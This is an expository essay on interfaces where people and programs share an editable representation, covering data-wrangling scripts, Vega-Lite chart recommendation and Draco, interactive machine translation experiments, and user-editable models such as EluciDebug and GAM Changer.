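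None of this guarantees that the script is right. Suppose next year's file lacks the heading for Arizona. Line 7 will then copy "Alaska" down beside Arizona's figures. Every cell in the State column will contain a real state, and the bar above it will be green. The error will cause a problem at line 9, because Alaska will have two rates for 2004, but an analyst who stops at line 8 will get no warning.

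Previews can't reveal such a problem because they show only the data already in the table. Several text patterns may select the same words in the current file but different words in a later one. People with programming experience read both the descriptions and the previews, but those with little experience relied almost entirely on the previews. "I just look at the picture," one said. A readable script should also be most useful to these people, since they can't easily write their own.

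### Buckaroo and AI assistants

*Towards Scalable Visual Data Wrangling via Direct Manipulation* (Rezig, Mayerhofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system, Buckaroo, that looks for conflicts a check of whole columns would miss. It divides a table into groups, such as incomes in Bhutan or incomes of people with a bachelor's degree, and shows each group's errors on charts. The user clicks on a faulty group, previews possible repairs and applies one. As with Wrangler, the user can undo changes and export the whole sequence as a script, here in Python.

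Grouping also shows how one repair can cause another problem. For example, deleting the rows for everyone in Bhutan with an income of zero may leave too few people in the bachelor's-degree group. Buckaroo tracks which groups share rows, rechecks the affected ones after each repair, and ranks repairs partly by how few new errors they cause. However, it can count only the errors its detectors recognise, so a repair that replaces missing incomes with plausible but false ones could rank highly. The evidence is still thin. Two chief technology officers reviewed a prototype and thought it would be useful, though they worried about charts crowded with errors. In speed tests, Buckaroo removed or filled in values in under a second on tables of up to about 250,000 rows.

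Many people now give the whole job to a chatbot. He, Rezig and colleagues (2026), in *How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling*, compared this with three other approaches. They hired 40 freelancers experienced in data wrangling and assigned each a main tool: Excel, ChatGPT, the programming notebook Jupyter, or OpenRefine, a menu-based cleaning tool and the closest of the four to Wrangler. The freelancers cleaned a table of video-game ratings and a table of used cars. The researchers then measured how closely each result matched several reasonable versions they had prepared.

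No tool was consistently best. Only a few people with each tool came close to the prepared versions on the games task, and results for the cars varied widely among users of the same tool. The researchers call the study exploratory and make no statistical claims. Their measure is rough because one of the prepared versions replaced missing ratings with zero, which few analysts would defend. Participants could also use outside help, and many in the other groups asked an AI system for formulas or advice.

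The observations of how people worked are more informative. Those using ChatGPT generally finished sooner and reported little frustration, but their tables were not reliably better. Some felt confident in its step-by-step summaries, and He and colleagues suspect that users trusted it too much. ChatGPT did not correct its mistakes unless the user spotted them, and users could not easily inspect the steps between request and result. The freelancers used ChatGPT 5.2, and newer models may well make fewer errors, but a user who can't see the steps will still struggle to find those that remain.

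Silent errors also occurred without AI. Some OpenRefine users thought they had removed rows when they had only hidden them. But OpenRefine also kept a history, which one person used to undo a faulty change. One Excel user, by contrast, used a formula to create a new column with the original's gaps filled. When he deleted the original, the new column broke because the formula depended on it. He then gave up and deleted every column in which he could see missing values.

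He and colleagues suggest that an AI system could work through a domain-specific language, which would give people a separate record of what it had done to their data. Other researchers get language models to set out an analysis as steps people can edit. The 2026 study tested neither approach. It also left out Trifacta, Wrangler's direct descendant, because the version with its core features cost too much. The study therefore can't show whether people who use AI would catch more mistakes if they had a script like Wrangler's to read.

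## A chart description that person and program both write

The analyst in the Wrangler example knew what her finished table should look like, but in exploratory analysis people often don't know what they are looking for. They draw a chart, notice something odd, draw another to look into it, and gradually work out which questions the data can answer.

Heer lists two common ways for analysis to go wrong: people overlook faults in the data, or they fixate on a few relationships. Two captions in his slides, "Violent Infants!" and "Marauding Centenarians!", read like the first kind of mistake, made by someone who charted offenders' ages without noticing that a clerk had entered missing ages as 0 or 100. On fixation, Wongsuphasawat, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *Voyager* that analysts should look at every variable before studying relationships. Many don't, because they settle on a question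 too early or find it tedious to specify each chart by hand.

Voyager, the charting tool in Heer's case studies, suggests charts of variables the analyst hasn't asked about. The person and the program both describe charts in Vega-Lite, a small formal language the researchers developed for this purpose.

### A chart in a few lines

This Vega-Lite description produces a scatter plot of 406 cars:

```
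{
  "data": {"url": "cars.json"},
  "mark": "point",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "Horsepower", "type": "quantitative"},
    "y": {"field": "Miles_per_Gallon", "type": "quantitative"}
  }
}
```

The "data" line names the file, and "mark" sets the shape that represents each car. "Encoding" assigns fields, which are columns of the table, to visual channels such as position, colour and size. "Type" records whether a field contains quantities, dates, ordered categories ("ordinal") or unordered ones ("nominal"). The software supplies default tick marks, colours and fonts, which the person can override.

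Adding one line to the encoding colours the dots by region and produces a legend:

```
"color": {"field": "Origin", "type": "nominal"}
```

The analyst can now see that the cars with high horsepower and low mileage are mostly American.

An edit can also correct a mistake. Suppose the file codes the three regions as 1, 2 and 3. Voyager treats whole numbers with few distinct values as ordered categories, so it would shade the regions from light to dark, as if region 3 had more of something than region 1. Changing "ordinal" to "nominal" gives each region its own hue.

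Few people would want to type these lines. *Voyager 2*, by Wongsuphasawat, Qu and colleagues, describes the second version of the tool, in which people drag field names onto "shelves" labelled x, y, colour and so on. Each change on the shelves updates the description to match.

### From one chart to its neighbours

Voyager 2 bases its suggestions on the chart the person is currently looking at. It copies the description and puts question marks where something could vary. To suggest an extra category for the scatter plot, for example, it adds this line:

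```
{"channel": "?", "field": "?", "type": "nominal"}
```

The program then fills the gaps in every permitted way. For example, it can show Origin by colour, Origin by shape or the car's name by colour. It leaves out combinations that would mislead, such as using shapes to show a quantity. It groups the charts that show the same fields, keeps the one from each group that people should find easiest to read, and sorts the remaining charts by field name.

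Judgements about readability draw on perception experiments. Heer's slides rank the channels by how accurately people compare proportions with them. Position on a common scale comes first, followed by length, slope, angle, area, volume and colour.

Voyager 2 suggests extra fields to add to a chart, summaries such as averages and histograms, and other ways to draw the same data. Before the person chooses anything, it shows one small chart for each field. Each suggestion adds at most one field, which keeps the list short. If a chart uses two of a table's nine fields, for example, there are seven ways to add one more field but 21 ways to add two.

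People can use the question marks too, and a button turns any group of suggestions into the query that produced it. In Wrangler, a person could edit a suggested statement, and here they can also edit the question that the program answered. However, this took some getting used to. In the study of Voyager 2, all 16 participants used the opening summaries, but only four used the shelf that leaves the channel open.

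### Design rules as constraints

The first Voyager ranked charts by a weighted sum of features, with weights that the researchers set by hand through trial and error. In *Formalizing Visualization Design Knowledge as Constraints*, Moritz, Wang and colleagues wanted to move such rules out of individual programs so that anyone could inspect and reuse them. Their system, Draco, stores each design rule as a separate logical statement.

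A hard constraint rules a chart out. One forbids using shape to show a quantity. A soft constraint expresses a preference, such as putting dates on the x-axis, and has a weight. Draco adds up the weights of the soft constraints that a chart breaks:

Cost(v) = w₁n₁(v) + w₂n₂(v) + … + wₖnₖ(v)

Here wᵢ is the weight of constraint i and nᵢ(v) is the number of times chart v breaks it. Draco recommends the chart with the lowest cost.

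Take two charts that show horsepower, mileage and region. Chart A puts horsepower and mileage on the axes and shows region by colour. Chart B puts horsepower and region on the axes and shows mileage by the size of the dots. Neither has a number axis that starts at zero. With made-up rules and weights, the costs are:

| Soft constraint | Weight | Times A breaks it | Times B breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
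| Don't show a quantity by size | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't show a category by colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start number axes at zero | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Cost** | | **3** | **5** |

Draco would recommend chart A. A designer who disagrees can see that the rule about size decided it. Cutting that rule's weight from 4 to 1 lowers B's penalty to 2, so Draco recommends B instead. But the same edit lowers the penalty of every other chart that uses size, including charts the designer hasn't thought about. Moritz and colleagues warn that local changes to the weights may have unexpected global effects.

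They therefore had Draco learn weights from pairs of charts that perception experiments had ranked. Let x₁ and x₂ list how often each chart in a pair breaks each rule, and let y be −1 if the first chart is better and +1 if the second is. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L = average of max(0, 1 − y w·(x₁ − x₂)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is zero for a pair when the better chart's cost is at least 1 lower than the other's. The second term discourages large weights, and λ controls how strongly. In the example, A's cost is 2 lower than B's, so the pair adds no penalty if people did better with A. If they did better with B, it adds 3, and training would lower the weight on size or raise the other two.

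The training data came from two perception studies that covered only a limited range of charts, so the learned weights are unreliable outside that range. Designers can still correct them, since *Draco 2* (2023) keeps its default weights in a separate file and lets designers set weights by hand or have them learned. *Visual Analytics for Understanding Draco's Knowledge Base* presents a tool that highlights the rules each recommended chart breaks.

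Writing design advice as rules can also expose conflicts in it. Moritz and colleagues suggest that researchers could add a new guideline to Draco and check whether it contradicts existing ones. They also propose using Draco as a spell checker for charts. It could already report broken rules, and they planned to add automatic correction.

*DracoGPT* (2024) applies the same approach to language models, fitting Draco's weights to their chart preferences. This gives designers a readable summary of what a model tends to prefer. But editing those weights changes only Draco's recommendations, not the language model.

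### What the Voyager studies found

Each version of Voyager had its own study, with 16 participants who had analysed data before. They spent up to 30 minutes exploring each of two unfamiliar tables, one about films and one about aircraft striking birds. They used Voyager for one table and, for the other, PoleStar, a tool modelled on Tableau in which people build every chart themselves. PoleStar also uses Vega-Lite, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of Voyager's suggestions.

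The main measure was the number of different sets of fields that appeared in participants' charts. The researchers also counted the sets that people interacted with, for example by bookmarking a chart or holding the mouse over it.

| Average per session | PoleStar | Voyager | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, sets shown | 30.6 | 99.6 | 3.2 |
| First study, sets interacted with | 27.2 | 40.6 | 1.5 |
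| Second study, sets shown | 23 | 102 | 4.4 |
| Second study, sets interacted with | 17 | 41 | 2.4 |

In his slides, Heer says that Voyager leads people to see over four times as many sets of variables as PoleStar does, and to interact with over twice as many. Both figures come from the study of Voyager 2. The ratios are higher than in the study of the first Voyager because the second group covered less with PoleStar, while the totals for the two versions of Voyager were nearly the same. Both studies came before Draco, so they didn't test its learned weights.

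The breadth of the first version was a drawback when people had a specific question. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Voyager for exploring, but 15 preferred PoleStar for answering specific questions. Voyager 2 largely fixed this by letting people build any chart by hand. For specific questions, seven participants had no preference, five leaned towards PoleStar and four towards Voyager 2.

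Suggestions also led people to overlook fewer fields. In the second study, participants never interacted with 21% of the fields in PoleStar, compared with 7% in Voyager 2, yet they rated their analyses as equally comprehensive with either tool. People apparently don't notice what they have missed, which is a good reason to have a program show it to them.

The participant who worried about starting to "think less" took part in this second study. The remark led Wongsuphasawat and colleagues to ask whether ready-made suggestions might erode independent thought, but they didn't measure it. Suggested charts took up 47% of the time participants spent with charts, which shows that participants relied on them but not that they thought less. A participant in the first study said they scanned charts for trends with Voyager, while PoleStar made them think of a question first.

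### More charts, more false patterns

That difference matters because a person who looks at enough charts will find patterns that are only chance. Suppose a table contains only noise and each set of fields has a 5% chance of showing a convincing pattern. Someone who sees 23 sets can expect about one false pattern, and someone who sees 102 can expect about five. If we count only the sets that people interacted with, the expected numbers are about one and two. These estimates are only a rough guide, because real sets of fields overlap and people don't apply a 5% test by eye.

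Heer says that Voyager's goal is to support systematic exploration "without exacerbating false discovery". Neither study tested this, because the researchers didn't check whether the patterns people bookmarked were real. Participants bookmarked about the same number of charts with each tool, so they weren't treating every suggestion as a discovery. But choosing nine charts from about 100 carries a higher risk of picking flukes than choosing nine from 23.

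Voyager 2 limits the danger somewhat by sorting suggested fields by type and name rather than by how striking their patterns are. For larger tables, though, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues consider sorting by measures such as outliers or the strength of a relationship, which would tend to move flukes up the list along with real findings.

Users may also want the riskier suggestions. In *Deconstructing Categorization in Visualization Recommendation* (2021), participants found suggestions most useful when they added a field to the current chart or narrowed it to a subgroup. Each subgroup is another chance to find an accidental pattern, usually in fewer rows. The standard protection is to set aside part of the data before exploring, then check each pattern on that part. A readable chart description makes this check easy because the analyst only has to change the "data" line.

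### Charting with language models

Voyager can rearrange and summarise existing fields, but many charts need new ones. To plot how countries rank by their share of renewable energy, someone first has to calculate the shares and the ranks. *Data Formulator* (2023) gives this job to an AI model. The user names the new field, the model writes the code to calculate it, and the user can inspect and refine the code.

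*Data Formulator 2* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines typed requests with shelves like Voyager's. An analyst drags "Year" to the x-axis, types the name of a new field, "Rank", on the y-axis, and adds a short instruction. The program fills in a Vega-Lite template, leaving the details of the new field open. A language model writes Python code to calculate the ranks, and the program runs it and completes the chart. If the analyst then swaps the axes or changes the colours, the program edits the description without calling the model.

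The chart description is therefore a shared representation, but many of the possible errors now lie outside it. Suppose the analyst asks for the five countries with the highest carbon emissions. The model's code might use total emissions over 20 years or only the latest year's, and the chart description could be identical in both cases. Users can read the code and the model's step-by-step explanation. To correct a calculation, they usually revise their instruction or add another. The program keeps earlier versions of the data with the instructions that led to them, so users can go back and try a different branch.

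Wang and colleagues asked eight employees of a large company to reproduce 16 charts from two analyses by an experienced data scientist. Twelve of the charts needed new calculations. Everyone finished, though six people needed hints. Participants took an average of 19 minutes to complete the first seven charts and 33 minutes to complete the other nine. Several said that the work would have been harder with a chatbot or their usual tools, but the study had no comparison group. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models write much better code.

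Two of the hints concerned conflicts between the typed instruction and the shelves. Participants had asked for colours in the instruction but left the colour shelf empty, and couldn't understand why the chart had no legend. In a later version, the language model checks for such discrepancies and chooses which fields to use before it writes the code. This avoids the confusion, but the model then resolves a conflict the user may not know about.

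*Raiven* (2026) takes Heer's approach further by having a language model use a domain-specific language instead of writing free-form code. Its user study compared this with how seven visualization experts normally made charts with general-purpose models. The experts recreated three dashboards from printed pictures.

The participants in the Data Formulator 2 study also had pictures of most of the charts they were asked to make. Such tasks test whether people can produce a chart they already have in mind, which is where an editable description should help most. These tasks can't show whether someone exploring a new table with a language model would overlook a faulty column or mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

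## A translation that person and machine write together

Translators usually have a clearer goal than people exploring data, because the original text determines most of what they have to say. They also don't need a specially designed language like Vega-Lite, since the person and the program can both write ordinary sentences. In Predictive Translation Memory, the translation tool among Heer's case studies, the shared representation is an unfinished translation. As the translator types a sentence, the program keeps proposing a way to finish it.

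### Post-editing and interactive translation

In post-editing, a person corrects a translation after the machine has finished it. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) gives an example from an encyclopedia article on schizophrenia. Google Translate rendered "loss of train of thought" as "la perte d'un train de la pensée", which suggests a railway train to a French reader. The translator replaced "train" with "fil" (thread), the word French uses in this idiom. The translator also made the subject plural, changing "celui-ci" to "ceux-ci", and then had to change the verb from "peut" to "peuvent" to match.

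In interactive translation, the machine revises its proposal whenever the person types. After "ceux-ci", it would look for a continuation that suits a plural subject and could offer "peuvent" itself, so the translator might not have to change the verb separately.

Green, Heer and Manning, in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI* (2015), trace the idea to Martin Kay, who proposed a "translator's amanuensis" in 1980. Bar-Hillel had advised in 1951 against putting the person in the middle of the process. Kay expected the machine to point out doubtful translations while it had the user's attention, to stop early mistakes from spreading, and to learn from the record of the work. Early systems fell well short of this. One from Brigham Young University needed about 30 minutes of a person's time for a 250-word document, about as long as a human translator would take to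 write a first draft.

### How Predictive Translation Memory works

*Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes the tool's interface, which shows the whole document with each source sentence directly above its translation. The machine's proposal is in grey and the translator's own text is in black. As the translator types, blue shading marks the source words that the black text already covers, so untranslated words are easy to spot.

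A menu at the cursor shows up to four ways to continue the translation. Each is a complete unit such as a noun phrase, because people find these easier to judge than the arbitrary word strings that the translation system uses internally. Pointing at a source word shows possible translations of that word alone. A keyboard shortcut accepts the entire grey text, which turns the task back into post-editing.

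Take the German sentence "Den Patienten untersuchte der Arzt gestern". It means that the doctor examined the patient yesterday, but German can put the patient first and show by the form of the article who did what. A program that follows the word order too closely may get the roles backwards. Suppose it gives its candidates these made-up scores:

| Typed so far | Best translation that begins this way | Score |
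|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The patient examined the doctor yesterday | 5.0 |
| The doctor | The doctor examined the patient yesterday | 4.6 |
| The patient was | The patient was examined by the doctor yesterday | 4.1 |

A post-editor would have to swap the two nouns, but here the translator types "The doctor" and the machine rearranges the rest of the sentence. Typing "The patient was" also leads to a correct translation, with a different emphasis.

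Green and colleagues call the method prefix decoding. The program chooses

ê = the e with the highest w · φ(e, f), among all e that begin with h

Here f is the source sentence, h is what the translator has typed, and e is a candidate translation. φ(e, f) is a list of numbers describing the candidate, such as a score for how well its phrases match the source, and w gives each number a weight. The system uses the same formula without the condition on h to translate a sentence for post-editing.

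The program repeats this search after every change. Users found it sluggish when the search took longer than about 300 milliseconds, which ruled out some features that would have improved the translations.

Translators also type things the system has never seen, such as new names and spelling mistakes, and then no candidate would begin with h. The program therefore adds temporary, low-scoring rules that let any source word correspond to the unfamiliar one. As a result, it accepts a typing error as readily as a rare surname. It never checks the black text for mistakes. A translator who types only "The patient" will still see the backwards sentence.

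### What the two sides share

The translator and the program share the text of the translation, and both can edit it. They only partly share the alignment, the record of which source words correspond to which translated ones. The program computes the alignment and shows it to the translator as shading, but the translator can change it only by changing the words. Green and colleagues found the raw alignments too messy to show people, so the interface filters them first.

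The translator and the program do not share the model's parameters, the weights in w. The translator never sees these weights, and typing doesn't change them, so unless someone retrains the program, it may mistranslate the same technical term again in the next sentence.

### The 2013 experiment

Before building the tool, Green, Heer and Manning tested whether machine suggestions helped translators, since earlier studies disagreed. They hired 48 freelancers to translate from English, 16 each into Arabic, French and German. The texts were four Wikipedia paragraphs, 27 sentences in all. Each translator did some sentences unaided and edited Google's machine translation of the others. Raters hired online then compared pairs of translations of each sentence.

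Post-editing was faster and gave better translations in all three languages. The quality gain was least certain for German (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the other two). The researchers controlled for differences between translators and between sentences, which many earlier studies had not done.

69% of the translators said post-editing was the fastest interface, and only 15% disagreed that the suggestions were useful. One translator, who didn't know the suggestions came from Google, said they were far better than Google's. Green and colleagues think translators may have based their opinion of machine translation on older systems.

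### The 2014 experiment

The second experiment compared post-editing with the new interactive tool. Green and colleagues recruited 16 professional translators for French to English, which they considered easy for a machine, and 16 for English to German, which they considered very hard. Each group had about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, slightly more than a normal day's work. Every translator used both modes, on different sentences, and could not pause for more than three minutes. After excluding three people, mostly because of misunderstood instructions or technical trouble, the researchers estimated these results:

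| | Post-editing | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, seconds per sentence | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| English to German, seconds per sentence | 51.8 | 63.3 |
| French to English, chance of winning a comparison | 47.2% | 52.7% |
| English to German, chance of winning a comparison | 47.4% | 46.7% |

The last two rows come from professional raters who ranked translations of the same sentence. Post-editing was clearly faster in both language pairs. According to the paper's abstract, interactive work produced better translations in both pairs, but the difference was significant only for French to English, and for German post-editing ranked very slightly better. Green and colleagues took this to mean that the interactive mode helps when the machine's suggestions are already good. With only two language pairs, other differences between them could also explain the result.

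The time comparison may be unfair to the interactive mode. The translators had all post-edited professionally, but none had used the interactive mode before, and their training was a four-minute video and some practice. Many said they could become as fast with it as with post-editing. Green's thesis, *Mixed-initiative natural language translation* (2014), reports a significant learning curve and suggests that practice may close the gap, though an experiment this short can't show that it would.

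### Measuring a correction

The researchers measured editing effort by HTER, short for human Translation Edit Rate. It is roughly the share of words that a person has to change:

HTER = edits needed / words in the corrected translation

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a word or phrase. (Do Carmo (2020), in *Comparing Post-editing based on Four Editing Actions against Translating with an Auto-Complete Feature*, defines editing by the same four actions.)

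One of the French medical sentences contained "une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure". The machine wrote "previous chemotherapy line", and two translators wrote "one previous line of chemotherapy". Changing the first into the second takes three edits, which are inserting "one", moving "chemotherapy" to the end and inserting "of". Dividing three edits by the five words in the translators' version gives an HTER of 0.6, or 60%.

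HTER counts changes without regard to their importance, so inserting "not" into a drug warning counts as one edit, just as inserting "of" does here. HTER also doesn't count the time a translator spends deciding that a sentence needs no change.

### Retraining from corrections

After the experiment, Green and colleagues used the corrections to adjust the system's weights. For each source sentence, the system lists several candidates, and the training program ranks them by how little editing each would need to match the human version. It then looks for weights that reduce

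L = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

Here qᵢ is the share of its preference that the system gives candidate i, and pᵢ is the share it should give, which is larger for candidates that need less editing.

Suppose there are only two candidates for the chemotherapy phrase. "One line of chemotherapy before" needs two edits to match the correction, so its HTER is 0.4, and "previous chemotherapy line" has the 0.6 from above. The researchers' formula gives them target shares of about 0.70 and 0.30. If the system's current shares are 0.3 and 0.7, which favor the worse candidate, L is about 0.95. If new weights change the shares to 0.6 and 0.4, L falls to about 0.63. The retrained system did produce "one line of chemotherapy before", which is slightly clumsy but exactly what two other translators had written.

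The interactive tool also logged which source words the translator's phrases corresponded to, and the researchers added this information to the features the system could learn from. They retrained on the first three sentences of each screen and tested on the last two. HTER fell as follows, in edits per 100 words:

| Corrections used | Before | Retrained | Retrained with log features |
|---|---|---|---|
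| French to English, interactive | 28.28 | 26.96 | 26.40 |
| English to German, interactive | 44.05 | 43.99 | 42.35 |
| English to German, post-edited | 41.05 | 40.34 | (not available) |

For German, interactive work reduced HTER by 1.70 points and post-editing reduced it by 0.71. But the interactive corrections alone reduced it by only 0.06 points, and the rest came from the log features. Green and colleagues acknowledge that a separate alignment program could extract similar features from post-edited text, so the advantage may come more from the record the tool kept than from the way people worked.

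The gains are also small, at fewer than two edits per 100 words. The test compared new machine output with corrections that people had already written, so it didn't measure whether anyone worked faster with the retrained system. Green, Heer and Manning cite a separate 2014 study in which post-editors noticed the difference and made fewer changes to the output of a system that had learned from earlier edits.

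Retraining gives people much less control than editing a sentence does. The original system translated "depending on the file" as "abhängig von der Datei". Six translators preferred "je nach Datei", keeping the word for "file". The retrained system picked up "je nach" but changed "Datei" to "Dokument". HTER improved even though only one of the translators had used that word. The retraining also combined several people's corrections, so it tested whether the system could learn what translators tend to write, not one person's style.

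### Words in the translator's head

Translators have long disliked post-editing. A 1993 review of user studies called it an "extremely boring, tedious and unrewarding chore", and The ATA Chronicle's *Beyond Post-Editing* (2015) criticizes it for often forcing people to correct faulty output. Another complaint is that suggestions influence the words translators choose. Robert Beyer, a physicist who post-edited Russian papers in the 1960s, doubted that the result read as smoothly as one he would have written from scratch.

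The 2013 experiment confirmed that suggestions influence wording. In all three languages, post-edited translations were closer to Google's version than unaided ones were. Raters still preferred the post-edited translations, so the influence improved quality on average. But it could also make translations more alike, and a translator who has just read an acceptable phrase may not look for a better one. Several participants pasted the suggestion elsewhere and copied only the parts they wanted, apparently to see it without having to start from it.

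Interactive translation may make people rely less on the machine's first suggestion. In a 2014 study, final translations differed more from that suggestion when people worked interactively than when they didn't. HTER, which measures this difference, was 24.1% compared with 23.5% for French to English, and 39.6% compared with 37.2% for English to German. But the interactive tool made new suggestions at every step, and these could influence people too. HTER would miss that influence because it compares the final text only with the first suggestion.

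### What newer translation systems changed

The 2014 tool used a phrase-based system, which assembled sentences from a large table of short translated phrases. Neural networks and then large language models have replaced this method. Most of these models write a sentence from left to right, choosing each word based on the source and the words before it. This makes interactive translation easier in one way, because a programmer can make the model continue the translator's text by supplying that text as the beginning of the output.

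Speed was an obstacle at first. *Technology for Interactive MT*, from Lilt, the company Spence Green co-founded, reports that an early neural system predicted continuations more accurately than Lilt's phrase-based system but took about a hundred times as long. The neural system wrote more grammatical sentences but tended to leave out important content words. Blue shading would help a translator notice such gaps, but it relies on an alignment. A phrase-based system produces one as it assembles a sentence, while a neural system usually needs an extra method to estimate one.

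Language models also accept instructions, so a translator can correct many sentences at once by asking for a more formal tone or for the same technical term throughout a document. The 2014 tool couldn't do that, but it guaranteed that the translator's own words would stay as typed. A chatbot that rewrites a whole page may alter sentences the translator has already settled.

All this limits how far the 2014 figures apply to current tools. When Geza Kovacs introduced tests of Predictive Translation Memory on Lilt's commercial platform in 2020, the evidence for the method still came from small experiments. Better first drafts leave less to correct, which may favour post-editing, but they also make the remaining errors harder to notice.

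### Highlighting likely errors

One response is to mark the words that are most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators and a neural system, translating biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. Twenty-four of them did the main editing, and the others prepared highlights or judged the results. For each language, three editors worked with each of four versions of the text:

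- one without highlights;
- one that highlighted words which at least two of three earlier professionals had changed;
- one with highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked;
- one that highlighted words the translation model itself was unsure of.

The researchers measured that uncertainty by running the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and checking how much each word's probability varied.

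No kind of highlighting made editors faster overall. On the biomedical texts, two-thirds of the editors were slower with highlights than without them, some taking twice as long, but the same share were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors may stop to check a highlighted medical term, while they can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

Italian editors changed more of the text when they saw highlights (12–16%, compared with 5% without them), while Dutch editors changed less (9–11%, compared with 14%). In a sample that other professionals checked, Italian texts had fewer remaining errors when editors saw the highlights based on earlier professionals' changes (an average of 44, compared with 98 without highlights), but Dutch texts had more (120, compared with 101). With three editors in each group, individual habits could explain much of these differences.

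The highlights helped most clearly with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, for example by negating a statement or altering a number, and editors with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error in both languages. Yet most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some found them distracting, and some ignored them after noticing errors that had no highlight. Few editors were convinced even by the highlights based on professionals' changes, so making highlights more accurate may not be enough to make them popular.

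### Editing in a language one only partly knows

Better models and the web have brought machine translation to the general public, as *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) describes. Unlike professional translators, many of the people who now rely on it can't judge both the source text and the translation. A recent immigrant, for example, may recognise that an English sentence sounds wrong without knowing how to repair it.

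Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, studied 45 pairs of people who had this problem. One member of each pair was a recent Chinese immigrant to the United States with moderate English, and the other was a native English speaker who knew about local housing. They texted for 30 minutes about which of two houses would suit an immigrant family, and each knew things the other did not. The immigrants wrote in Mandarin, and a neural system translated their messages into English.

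Each pair used one of three interfaces. In the first, the immigrant could only label each translation with a thumbs up or down, which the partner also saw. In the second, the immigrant could edit the English before sending it. The third added two paraphrases from a language model as hints.

| Average | Labelling | Editing | Editing with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control (1–7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
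| Pieces of information raised per pair | 6.20 | 7.93 | 9.00 |
| Immigrants' follow-up messages per piece | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement on priorities (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

For the last row, both people ranked five considerations, such as cost and schools, by their importance to the family, and the researchers compared the rankings. Editing made the immigrants feel more in control, and the pairs covered a wider range of topics. But the immigrants went into less depth, and the pairs ended up with less similar views of what the family needed. The partners saw no significant difference in the immigrants' control, and nobody reported a heavier workload with editing.

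The immigrants who couldn't edit the translations could label them instead, so the study doesn't show that editing is worse than sending a translation unchanged. The labels themselves may have helped, because a partner who sees a thumbs down knows that the sentence may not mean what it seems to and can ask about it. An edited sentence carries no such warning, even if the person who edited it was still unsure. Xiao and colleagues did not test an interface that allowed both editing and labelling, so their experiment can't separate any harm from editing from the effect of losing the labels.

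## Decision rules that users can rewrite

A decision rule applies to every later case, so a single edit can correct or spoil thousands of decisions, whereas the immigrants in the housing study changed only one message when they edited a translation. If a bank employee deletes "income too low" from a lending rule, the change affects future applicants.

Many accurate models contain no rules that a person could edit. Designers can either use a simpler model that people can edit directly or give a complex model a readable stand-in.

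### Editing a simple model

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues proposed that a program should explain each prediction and let the user correct the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into folders about hockey and baseball. It showed the words it relied on, with a bar for each topic. The user could add or remove words, or drag a bar up to make a word count for more.

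EluciDebug used naive Bayes, a method that estimates how likely each word is in each topic:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is how often the word occurs in messages already filed under the topic, and p is a constant, usually 1, that stops unseen words from getting a probability of zero. Raising a word's bar raises its p. Suppose the program knows ten words, which occur a total of 40 times in the hockey messages, and "stanley" accounts for three of those. The probability of "stanley" is then 4/50, or 0.08. If the user raises its p to 5, the probability becomes 8/54, or about 0.15, as if the word had occurred four more times.

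In an experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a message sorter that started with ten filed messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version that only let them file messages under the right topic. The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the system. They also built better sorters (0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), although they filed an average of 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the other group.

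However, these sorters used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt them using every word in the filed messages, the sorters from people who had only filed messages scored higher, at 0.94 versus 0.87. Explaining corrections is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

### Reshaping curves

A generalized additive model adds up a separate contribution from each attribute:

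s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve, and the model turns the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts drag, flatten or smooth these curves. The curves are the model itself, so the edits take effect exactly as drawn.

One model had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to admit might deny these patients the care that had protected them. The researchers and a physician therefore set asthma's contribution to zero. In a made-up example, if a patient's total score were −1.5 and asthma contributed −0.5 of it, this change would raise the total to −1.0 and the predicted risk from 18% to 27%.

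They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, or two extra errors among 5,000 patients. But overall accuracy can hide an edit's effect on a small group. This edit affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients, and it produced a false alarm for one in 14 of them.

Other corrections reduce accuracy more. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) edited a model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One curve showed a lower risk where groundwater was very shallow, which contradicts the physics. The training data included only 21 such sites, and the ground had spread at two of them, probably because of factors missing from the model, such as soil type. Correcting this and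 similar faults reduced accuracy by 4–5%. The original curve fitted Christchurch, New Zealand, where the data came from, but it might predict poorly in a city with different soil.

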